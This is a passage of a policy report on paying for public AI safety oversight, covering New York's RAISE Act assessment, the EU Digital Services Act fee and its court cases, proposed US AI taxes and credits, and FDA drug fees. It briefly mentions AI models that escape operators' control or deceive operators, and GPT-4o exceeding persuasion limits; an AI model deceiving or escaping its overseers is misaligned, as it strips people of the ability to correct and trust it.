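These companies must pay for "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers, will handle most of the administration. It must set up a channel for reporting safety incidents and review the reports, which developers have to send within 72 hours. It also receives summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. It keeps a public list of the companies that have filed their paperwork, and from 2028 it must publish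 an annual report.

The act does not require the office to test models or fund research, so the only public AI safety work the charge covers is fairly light supervision. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before approving the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The office can add reporting requirements by writing rules, and developers would then pay for the extra work. It's less clear whether developers must also pay for the state attorney general's lawyers, who would sue companies that break most of the act's other rules.

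New York added the charge late in the legislative process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite much of it to match California's AI safety law. MultiState notes that neither earlier versions of the New York bill nor the California law included the charge. California's law, which took effect a year before New York's, imposes broadly similar duties, but developers will pay for the supervision only in New York.

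### What happens to a company that does not pay

A developer that does not pay its share may not legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, but the specific penalties are much milder. After a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. The statement covers basic facts such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than $1,000 every half second.

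If a company doesn't pay its assessment, the office can impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that the company owes double, or only that the office can collect the original debt. On the second reading, a company would lose little by paying late, since the act adds no interest. The office would then have to rely on the ban to enforce payment, but New York seems unlikely to shut down ChatGPT over an unpaid assessment.

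### A bill without a rule for dividing it

Developers must pay "in pro rata shares", but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The shares could be based on revenue, training compute or the number of models, or each company could pay the same amount. The office can write rules to carry out the act, so the department can probably choose the basis without new legislation. It is unclear whether the department has done so yet.

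The choice between dividing the cost by revenue and dividing it equally matters most to the smallest company on the list. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and eight companies with combined worldwide revenue of $1 trillion must pay for it. A developer with revenue of $501 million would owe about $5,000 if shares were based on revenue, and $1.25 million if all eight paid equally. A conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion would owe $4 million under the revenue rule and $1.25 million under the equal one.

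New York's Department of Financial Services already recovers its costs from the firms it regulates. Under the state's Financial Services Law, insurers share the cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state, while the superintendent, who heads the department, decides what proportions are fair for banks. The nearest equivalent to the insurance rule would be to divide costs among AI developers in proportion to their AI revenue from New York customers. A company's bill would then not depend on its sales elsewhere, but developers that sell through cloud platforms may not know where the final customer is.

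Training compute would be a workable alternative, because every developer near the threshold has to count it to know whether the act applies. The office decides what the disclosure statement must contain, so it could ask for that count, or for revenue, in each filing. But statements last two years unless something material changes, and the figures could be out of date before then because revenue in this industry can grow twelvefold in a year.

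### The office called DIGIT

In January 2026 Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to oversee the state's AI rules. It would sit within DFS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). A month later DFS's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, told legislators that DIGIT would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, 2026). The RAISE Act requires an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent. DIGIT is the obvious candidate, although "stand-alone" doesn't quite match that description.

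DIGIT would also have a much wider job. The National Law Review lists social media, algorithmic pricing, synthetic performers in advertisements and AI chatbots among the subjects of the laws it would coordinate. AI developers owe only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so the state would have to separate that cost from the rest of DIGIT's spending. If DIGIT cost $20 million and its staff spent a quarter of their time on the RAISE Act, developers would owe $5 million. They would therefore have reason to dispute how staff recorded their time.

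The act sets no budget for the office and no cap on the assessment. That gives the state more freedom than a fixed fee would, because it can hire people as the work grows and recover the cost afterwards. DFS has some experience of building a specialist team quickly. Asrow told legislators that DFS had tripled the staff who regulate virtual currencies while she led that work, from 2022 to 2025. But a cautious governor could keep the office at five people however large the AI industry became.

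### The threat from Washington

Federal law could remove the charge. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to recommend legislation that would override state AI laws at odds with national policy, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding the RAISE Act would require either a law passed by Congress or a court ruling that the act conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

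The charge is especially vulnerable to Congress because it pays only for administering the act's other duties. If Congress abolished the duties to report incidents and publish safety plans, the office would have almost no costs left to recover, even if the new federal law never mentioned fees. MultiState suggests that limiting the act to models with some connection to New York may help against a challenge under the constitutional rule that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce, but that limit would not protect the act from Congress.

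### How the European Union divides its bill

The European fee is older than New York's assessment, so there are accounts and court judgments to learn from. It comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other harms. The European Commission directly supervises "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and charges their owners for that supervision.

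The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the yearly routine:

1. By 30 June, the Commission publishes an estimate of its supervision costs for the following year.
2. By 31 August, the companies send in their latest financial statements. The Commission uses the user numbers available on that day.
3. By 30 September, it tells each company its provisional fee, and the company has two weeks to comment.
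4. By 30 November, it sets the final fee, which the company must pay by 31 December.

The Commission therefore receives the money before the year it is spent. Any surplus or shortfall changes the fee for a later year.

The calculation is the pro rata formula with users as the charge base:

*basic fee = estimated costs × (U × T for the service ÷ the sum of U × T for all services)*

*U* is 1 for a service with 45 million to 54.9 million users and rises by 0.2 with each further step of 10 million users, so a service with 100 million users has a *U* of 2. *T* is the fraction of the year for which the service was under supervision. A service with 100 million users that comes under supervision halfway through the year therefore pays the same as one with 50 million users that is supervised for the whole year.

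The Commission then caps each company's fee at 0.05 per cent of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. It divides whatever it can't collect from capped companies among the others, and repeats the calculation if that pushes another company up to its cap.

Redistribution can cover the shortfall in the Commission's income only while some companies have enough profit to pay the difference. In 2025 the Commission charged €54.8 million in total. To collect that much at 0.05 per cent, it needs companies with combined profits of at least €110 billion. The owners of the largest platforms earn far more than that, so for now the condition is easy to meet.

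### A regulator that could not spend its fees

All the companies paid their 2025 fees on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Spending the money proved harder than collecting it. The Commission had expected supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025, but the actual cost was €42.6 million, which left more than a quarter of the estimate unspent:

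| Millions of euros, 2025 | Forecast | Spent | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 29.2 | 21.2 | 8.1 |
| Other costs | 29.0 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Total | 58.2 | 42.6 | 15.7 |

The surplus in staff funding came mainly from slow hiring. The Commission recruited 80 people for its DSA work, but later than planned, so chargeable work averaged about 138 full-time posts over the year. This is the clearest evidence so far that reliable funding alone does not produce a larger regulator. The companies had paid in advance and no legislature was holding the money back, but the Commission still could not fill the posts on schedule. A levy that grew with AI revenue could build up a surplus faster.

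The companies will get the benefit of the €15.7 million eventually, because the Commission must subtract it from the estimate for 2027.

Two thirds of the 138 posts were for contract staff, who cost the Commission about €127,000 a year on average, compared with €238,000 for permanent officials and temporary agents. The average across all posts was €153,000, roughly half of IFP's estimate for a technical employee at CAISI. An AI regulator that copied the DSA's staffing would struggle to compete for people who can test AI models.

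The other half of the spending went mostly on outside help and computer systems. It included €5 million for expertise from the EU's intellectual property agency and €1 million for the Commission's centre for studying algorithms. The Commission was a fairly active supervisor in 2025. It sent the companies more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal investigations and imposed the first fine under the DSA, on the social network X.

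The Commission also has to separate chargeable work from other work, as New York will if DIGIT takes on the RAISE Act. It counts only the time staff spend on the tasks listed in the law. General policy work and help with enforcement against smaller platforms cost another €3.6 million in 2025. That money came from the EU's general budget, so taxpayers paid about 8 per cent of the Commission's total DSA costs.

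### Years in court over how to count users

The Commission has been in court over the fee's charge base, the number of users, since the first fees, although that base looked simple when legislators wrote the DSA. Companies count their users in different ways, and some wanted their methods or figures kept confidential. For the 2023 fees, the Commission therefore used estimates from two outside analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and applied one method to all companies. It attached a description of the method to the decision it sent each company.

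TikTok and Meta sued. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the numbers that companies report themselves, and that it had no legal power to invent a method in this way. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union rejected the argument about reported numbers. It reasoned that the Commission must compare the sizes of the services to divide the bill, so one common method is fairer than several incompatible ones. The court also accepted estimates from outside firms.

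TikTok won on procedure. The DSA requires the Commission to set out its detailed method in a delegated act, a type of secondary law. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting one, and the European Parliament and national governments can object before it takes effect. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the method in an annex to individual decisions. The judges rejected its argument that it might have to rewrite a detailed delegated act every year as ways of estimating users improved, and on 10 September 2025 they annulled the fee decisions for both TikTok and Meta.

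Neither company got its money back immediately. The General Court accepted that immediate refunds might leave the Commission without the means to supervise anyone, so it kept the fees in force until the Commission could replace them. The Commission has at most 12 months to do so from the day the judgment becomes final. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* gives the more common summary, which is one year from the date of the judgment. The difference matters because the Commission has appealed in both cases (MLex, *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission*, 2026), and the 12 months do not begin while an appeal is pending.

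The Commission has been slow to set a method for counting platform users. In February 2026 it made this a lower priority, according to *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026). At the end of July, Garot found that it had still not adopted a delegated act on the subject, and in mid-August *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that there was still no clear method.

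By March 2026, eleven lawsuits over the fees were open: two for 2023, three for 2024 and six for 2025. Meta and TikTok have challenged their fees in all three years, and Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat have also challenged theirs. The sums are small for most of these companies. But the user count used to calculate the fee also determines whether a service comes under the strictest rules, so a company may have more at stake than its fee.

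Who counts as a user is also less clear than it sounds. In a separate case brought by Zalando, the court held that people count if the service shows them content, even if they never register, click or buy anything. Garot explains that the minimum visit ranges from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service, and that companies should avoid counting one person twice but may not track people to do so. The court was not concerned about overcounting, since a service with 80 million users passes a threshold of 45 million even if the count is a little high. That is reasonable for a threshold, but when the count is also used to divide a fee among companies, any error makes some pay too much and others too little.

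The European cases show why it is risky for New York to leave the charge base until later. The DSA named users as the base, but the Commission still lost because it set out the method for counting them in the wrong kind of legal document. The RAISE Act specifies neither the base nor the method. American courts would apply different rules, but a developer disputing its charge would have more to challenge than the platforms did.

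### What OpenAI would owe

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the European Union. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that this figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, a fraction of its users. A fee based on it would largely leave out people who use the chatbot to write code or talk through their problems.

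OpenAI will owe little or no fee for 2026, because a service counts towards the fee only from four months after the Commission notifies its owner. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the start of ChatGPT's new duties at the end of December 2026, whereas Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts it in January 2027. OpenAI would owe at most one day's share, less than €10,000, if the duties begin on 31 December, and nothing for 2026 if they begin in January.

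The first full-year fee would come at the end of 2027. Continuing the regulation's steps, 159.1 million users give a *U* of 3.2. Suppose that the total bill is again €54.8 million and that the other 27 designated services have an average *U* of 3, or about 150 million users each. ChatGPT's share is then

*€54.8 million × 3.2 ÷ (27 × 3 + 3.2) = €2.1 million*

If the others average only 100 million users, ChatGPT's share rises to €3.1 million.

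OpenAI will probably pay none of this, because the fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of worldwide profit and OpenAI does not make a profit. The regulation has no separate rule for losses, but its preamble states that the cap should reflect a company's ability to pay, "including in case of loss-making providers". The natural reading is that a loss-making company pays no fee. OpenAI would need a worldwide profit of about €4.2 billion before it paid the full €2.1 million. To benefit from the cap, it must also submit its accounts, because the Commission presumes that a company without the right documents has not reached its cap.

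The other companies would then cover ChatGPT's share, so Google would help pay for the supervision of a chatbot that competes with its own. This could still change, because TikTok also challenged the legality of the profit cap and the redistribution rule, and the General Court did not rule on either after annulling the decision on other grounds.

### No such fee for AI models

Any fees the companies pay under the DSA fund DSA supervision, which for ChatGPT covers matters such as illegal content, elections and the protection of children. They do not fund the AI Office to examine whether the underlying model could help with biological weapons or tends to escape its operators' control. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, has no equivalent yearly fee for developers of general-purpose models.

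The Commission has not been eager to extend the idea either. Germany and some members of the European Parliament wanted a similar fee under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest technology companies over their markets. But in July 2025 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said there were no current plans for one, according to Profit's *EU drops plan to levy oversight fees on big tech* (2025).

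The DSA's accounts give a rough idea of what a fee for AI models would have to raise. The AI Office's safety unit could grow to about 80 people with its latest recruits. At the DSA's average of €153,000 per post, a unit of that size would cost €12 million a year. If it also spent as much on outside experts and equipment as on staff, as the DSA supervisors do, the total would be about €25 million. Higher pay for technical specialists would raise that figure.

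Collecting €25 million would be easy, but under the DSA's cap of 0.05 per cent of yearly profit, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay nothing in any year they reported a loss. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns well over €50 billion a year, so its cap would exceed €25 million and it could end up paying for most of the supervision of its two main rivals. Legislators could avoid this by basing the cap on revenue or adding a minimum fee.

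## Proposals to charge AI companies and what the money would pay for

Politicians and businesspeople have proposed charges on AI companies that would raise far more than public AI safety work costs, but nearly all the money would go elsewhere, mostly to households and workers who lose their jobs. The few proposals aimed at safety, such as ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, seldom specify a rate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would instead cut taxes for companies that do more safety research. Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* would combine such cuts with penalties.

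| Proposer | Charge or credit | Expected yield | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | No estimate | Safety and ethical use | Appeal in a journal |
| ControlAI | Fees from regulated companies | No estimate | A licensing regulator | Campaign proposal |
| Senator Bernie Sanders, June 2026 | Half of each large AI company's shares, once | $7 trillion in shares | Payments to households, health care, education, housing | In a Senate committee |
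| Representative Greg Casar, August 2026 | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | No estimate | Public jobs | In House committees |
| Representative Andrea Salinas, August 2026 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres | $1.76 billion a year | Public lands, housing, waste sites, infrastructure | Introduced in the House |
| Senator Ron Wyden, August 2026 | A share of data centres' receipts | No estimate | Mainly displaced workers | Draft proposal |
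| Senator Mark Kelly, 2025 | Undecided | No estimate | Job training, energy, water, perhaps model testing | Policy roadmap |
| Mark Cuban, investor, May 2026 | Under 50 cents per million tokens | $10 billion a year | Federal debt | Personal proposal |
| Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, 2026 | A share of revenue in Europe | No estimate | European culture | Personal proposal |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 25% tax credit | None; it costs tax revenue | Companies' own safety research | Campaign proposal |
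| Eyal and Arbel | Tax credits and penalties | No estimate | Company research, plus public research paid for by penalties | Academic article |

The bills in Congress will lapse on 3 January 2027, when its current two-year term ends, unless both chambers pass them first.

### Money meant for safety

In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on public funders, as well as big technology companies, to spend one-third of their AI budgets on safety. A government research agency with $900 million for AI would have to reserve $300 million for safety work. None of the bills in the table would impose such a rule on public funders or companies.

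The nearest thing to a trial was OpenAI's pledge to give a safety team 20 per cent of its computing power. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and the team's leaders resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Nobody outside the company could check or enforce the pledge.

ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency that licenses AI. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and data centres would need one to run more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence. ControlAI suggests that the agency "could be funded through fees" from the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration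 partly is, and expects fees to make the agency act promptly. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has also proposed, drawing on drug regulation, that developers fund their regulator.

ControlAI does not specify who would pay how much. Its threshold for data centres is low, at about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022. A flat fee per licence would therefore fall on universities and small firms as well as the few companies that train the most capable models. The agency would have to refuse some licences, since ControlAI wants to ban superintelligent AI and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Each refusal would reduce the agency's income if companies paid every year for the licences they held, but not if they paid when they applied.

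A charge could also be used mainly to slow AI development, with money for safety as a by-product. One design taxes each training run in proportion to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Suppose the rate were set so that a model with 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), trained on 45 terabytes of text, owed $1 billion. A small model that detects skin cancer in photographs would then owe 73 cents.

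Such a tax treats AI like carbon emissions, where each tonne does about the same harm. But the first company to reach a new level of capability probably adds much more risk than the fifth to train a similar model, and the tax would charge them the same. Only a few companies are close to being first, so a government could require them to ask for permission instead. The tax would also raise less money for safety research the more it slowed training.

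Some members of Congress would have developers pay private inspectors instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill by Jay Obernolte, would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It covers developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety plan. The company may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Spending on audits would grow with the number of large developers without a vote in Congress, but the auditors' income would come from the companies they inspect.

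A House draft that Roll Call describes would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus any fees for licensing private inspectors. Inspectors, not developers, would pay these fees, which would probably be small. If twenty inspection firms each paid $50,000 a year, the fees would add 1 per cent to the centre's budget.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for public inspectors. Because the United States has only about five frontier developers, government staff could be faster and more independent than a private inspection industry, which would first have to be created. The paper reviews a framework under which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI can't block a release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, so the requirement is effective only if CAISI has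 enough staff to finish on time. If it had just enough staff for this year's models and developers released twice as many next year, it could evaluate only half of them on time. This is one of the better arguments for a budget that grows with the industry, although the number of models would track CAISI's workload more closely than revenue would.

### Money meant for other things

Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, involves by far the most money. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Each would make a one-time payment in newly issued shares, large enough to give the government half the company. A company with 100 million shares would give the government another 100 million, halving everyone else's stake. Conglomerates would have 90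 days to split off their AI businesses. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), and has gone no further.

A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, values the government's shares at $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5 per cent of that a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. That much cash may be hard to raise. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares, but he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Because the government would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion.

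The bill lists direct payments to the public, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for this money, but reserves none of it for AI safety work. It addresses safety through control of the companies. A seven-member commission, with "public safety" as one of its five goals, would vote the government's shares and put directors on each company's board. Those directors could put safety ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. One commissioner must have experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. The summary calls this a seat for "AI safety expertise", but under the bill a former product manager could fill it two years after leaving an AI company.

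The bill already pays the commission's running costs from the fund, so it would need only one more clause to fund safety work. A yearly 0.01 per cent of $7 trillion is $700 million, about seven times the regular budgets of AISI and CAISI combined.

Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would raise less money, but in cash. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent. If the 3 per cent rate applied to all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $100 billion in annualised revenue, it would raise $3 billion a year, or thirty times the budgets of AISI and CAISI.

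All of that money would pay for jobs. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* lists the fields that would benefit as childcare, education, health care, elder care, housing, infrastructure and scientific research. An AI safety laboratory might qualify under scientific research, but it would have to compete for funding as an employer. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the grants are for full-time jobs with health cover and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

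Two details of the bill would be useful in a safety levy. First, a company that runs an open-weight model to reduce its wage bill would pay the tax, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Most other charges do not cover this use, although a tax inspector would have to establish why the company had installed the model. Second, the tax rate rises with the harm that the money is meant to repair. No proposal in the table has a levy whose rate rises with the number of serious AI incidents.

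Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little revenue if AI does not replace millions of workers. That seems wrong, because the starting rates apply even when unemployment is low and would bring in billions.

*AI for America*, a roadmap from the office of Sen. Mark Kelly (D-Ariz.), comes closest to using an industry charge for public AI safety work. It proposes an AI Horizon Fund that would mainly pay for worker training and better energy and water supplies. But it also suggests that the fund could pay for research on responsible development, and that government agencies "supported by the AI Horizon Fund" could attack new models before release to find their weaknesses. Congress would not have to approve the spending every year, as it does with appropriations, where annual approval is the biggest weakness.

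Kelly's plan is still tentative. It lists several possible bases for the charge, including companies' use of power, water and land, profits from AI-driven advertising, and AI windfalls, but does not choose one. Testing is not one of the fund's two main purposes, so legislators could easily drop it. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* finds that safety gets much less attention in Kelly's plan than in the Biden administration's AI policy. It also offers a precedent for the fund, a pool that American telecommunications companies pay into to subsidise rural telephone and broadband service.

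Cuban's token tax would apply only to commercial providers and exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, Digital Today reports. TodayOnChain puts the tax's potential yield at $10 billion, which would require taxing at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year. A flat charge per token would fall hardest on cheap models. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 2 per cent to the price of a model that costs $25 per million and double the price of one that costs 50 cents. The charge would also be the same whatever the tokens were used for. The writer David Friedman objects that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis, according to The AI Daily Brief.

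Mensch's levy is unusual because the companies would get something in return. All commercial AI providers in Europe would pay a share of their revenue into a fund for culture, and nobody could sue them for training on material openly available online, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. This protection may be why the head of an AI company proposed the levy. The European Parliament opposes letting companies train on everything for a flat-rate payment.

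Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from model use without asking for anything in return. He wants to redistribute the money rather than spend it on oversight. Salinas and Wyden do not mention oversight in their proposals either, though Wyden asked the public how to use the revenue.

Public opinion helps to explain why most of the money would go to workers and households. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, to help those workers. In another, 64 per cent of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Voters who received a cheque or a job would notice it, but few people would notice a bigger budget for testing models. The polls suggest that a small charge for safety would not be unpopular, but a safety office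 would have to compete with much larger claims on the same money.

### Rewarding companies for their own safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that competition makes companies neglect safety. Its example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 after reportedly rushing the safety tests. An internal analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's limits for harmful persuasion.

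The group proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. A company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings and kept an up-to-date public plan for managing risks. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Suppose a company spent $100 million on such research last year and $140 million this year. The proposal's wording allows two readings. If the credit covers only the increase, the company saves $10 million in tax. If it covers all spending by a company that spends more than it did the year before, the company saves $35 million. Both versions are flawed because they compare spending only with the previous year. A company that alternated between $50 million and $100 million would earn a credit every second year without increasing its spending in the long run.

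A tax credit also does little for a company that owes no tax, so Google could use the credit immediately but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could not yet. The proposal does not provide for paying the credit in cash, so it would give the least help to some of the companies whose research matters most.

The return on tax relief for company research depends on how much of that research companies would have done anyway. If the relief is worth 25 per cent of research spending, the government gives up $100 million in revenue for every $400 million companies spend. If half of that research is new, the government gets $200 million of extra research for its $100 million. If only a tenth is new, it gets $40 million. The government breaks even when a quarter of the research is new, assuming a dollar of company research is worth as much as a dollar of public work.

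A tax credit may achieve more than public spending on some problems, such as finding ways to train a model not to deceive its operators, because companies have unreleased models, very large computing clusters and salaries that few governments can match. Governments also avoid the slow hiring that left the European Commission with unspent fees. But a company chooses which projects to do, so a credit can't fund supervision, or an experiment whose result might delay the company's next product. Public institutes such as AISI and CAISI exist mainly to test several companies' models in the same way and warn ministers about what they find, so a tax credit would be a poor replacement for them.

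The obvious danger is that companies would relabel other work as safety research to claim the tax credit. The eight qualifying fields in Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal include alignment and protection against attacks, but also data privacy, bias and "Human-AI Collaboration". A team that makes a chatbot more pleasant to work with could plausibly qualify under the last of these. The duty to publish is the best safeguard, because outsiders can see whether a paper is about safety. However, companies may withhold details for security reasons, and some of the most valuable safety research is sensitive. The proposal would also let the tax authority consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, about what should qualify. The credit would then depend on technical experts in government, whose salaries would still have to come from an appropriation.

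Eyal and Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products, along with tax penalties that escalate when companies do not comply. The penalty money would go to public safety research. They argue that AI companies keep the rewards of powerful models while everyone shares the harms. The customer credits would require someone, such as a public tester, to decide which products are safe. The penalties would be an awkward source of research money because they would raise the most when companies behaved badly and nothing if every company complied, so they could pay for occasional grants but not a permanent staff.

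### A brake on useful technology

Opponents of AI taxes argue that such taxes would discourage something society should want more of. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* points out that governments usually tax cigarettes or pollution to discourage them, whereas AI helps people make medical advances, translate languages and solve engineering problems. It quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare a tax on AI computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", which would have raised costs throughout the economy because steel went into almost everything. Korinek and Lockwood object less to taxing what final customers buy.

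Some of the proposers want a way to slow AI or the job losses it causes. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that the tax is meant "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program". Sanders wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Another argument is that the tax system already favours AI. Casar's office argues that the tax would help cancel a tax break that companies get when they automate a job. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

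A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues from history that governments should tax everything lightly rather than one industry heavily. The early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect money at ports and distilleries more easily than from every household. As the economy modernised, governments moved to broader taxes on income and consumption. The commentary argues that a special tax on tokens or computing would reverse that progress. Such a tax still tempts legislators because a few AI companies, like ports and distilleries, are easy to find.

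Other critics doubt that an AI tax would raise enough. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* concludes that none of the proposed taxes is likely to reduce the national debt much, and recommends taxing income from capital more effectively. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage the use of AI, but it would be hard to collect and might take years to raise significant revenue.

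These are good objections to a tax meant to replace income tax or repay the national debt, but they are much weaker against a charge for public AI safety work, which costs so little. A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million, slightly more than AISI and CAISI now have together. If companies passed on the whole cost, a customer paying $20 a month would pay 2 cents more, which would hardly slow anyone's use of AI.

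Companies might also move abroad, though a levy of 0.1 per cent would be too small to make that worthwhile. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objected that Cuban's tax would put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that other countries would welcome data centres blocked in the United States. Under Sanders's bill, a company that moved its headquarters overseas would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it still did significant business there.

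### A government that owns half of what it regulates

Sanders's bill raises a different problem, because it would make the government the largest shareholder in companies it is also supposed to supervise. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the bill would create "an entirely new regulatory regime", and the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns that the commission's power would extend well beyond the AI industry.

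Sanders replies that this power is the purpose of the bill, because private executives now make decisions that affect everyone, while the commission would be accountable to the public. Exactly half of the votes would be enough to block a shareholder resolution but not to pass one alone, which fits Sanders's aim of letting the public "stand up and say no". Board seats would also give the government inside information about every large AI company. CAISI now gets such information only if companies cooperate.

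The bill contains several protections against abuse. No more than four of the seven commissioners may belong to the same party. Commissioners may not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or work for one within five years after leaving the commission. The commission may not use its votes to coordinate competing companies.

The government would still have an interest in high share prices. If a new safety rule delayed the companies' next models and cut their market value by 1 per cent, the fund would lose $70 billion. The amount Congress could spend each year would fall by $3.5 billion, about thirty-five times the current budgets of AISI and CAISI, and every American's yearly payment would fall by about $10. Politicians who wanted to tighten the rules would have to defend that loss to voters. The bill also lists "financial solvency" alongside public safety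 among the commission's goals.

A levy on revenue would create a weaker version of the same conflict. If a safety office were funded by 0.1 per cent of the industry's revenue, a rule that cut that revenue by 1 per cent would also cut the office's budget by 1 per cent, but households would lose nothing.

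## Drug companies' fees and the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale in the United States, and since 1992 drug companies have paid a growing share of the cost. ControlAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute both look to drug regulation as a model for AI. The fees are a form of cost recovery, so they don't rise with drug sales. In return for them, the FDA promised the companies that it would work faster, a condition that neither New York nor the European Union has attached to its charge.

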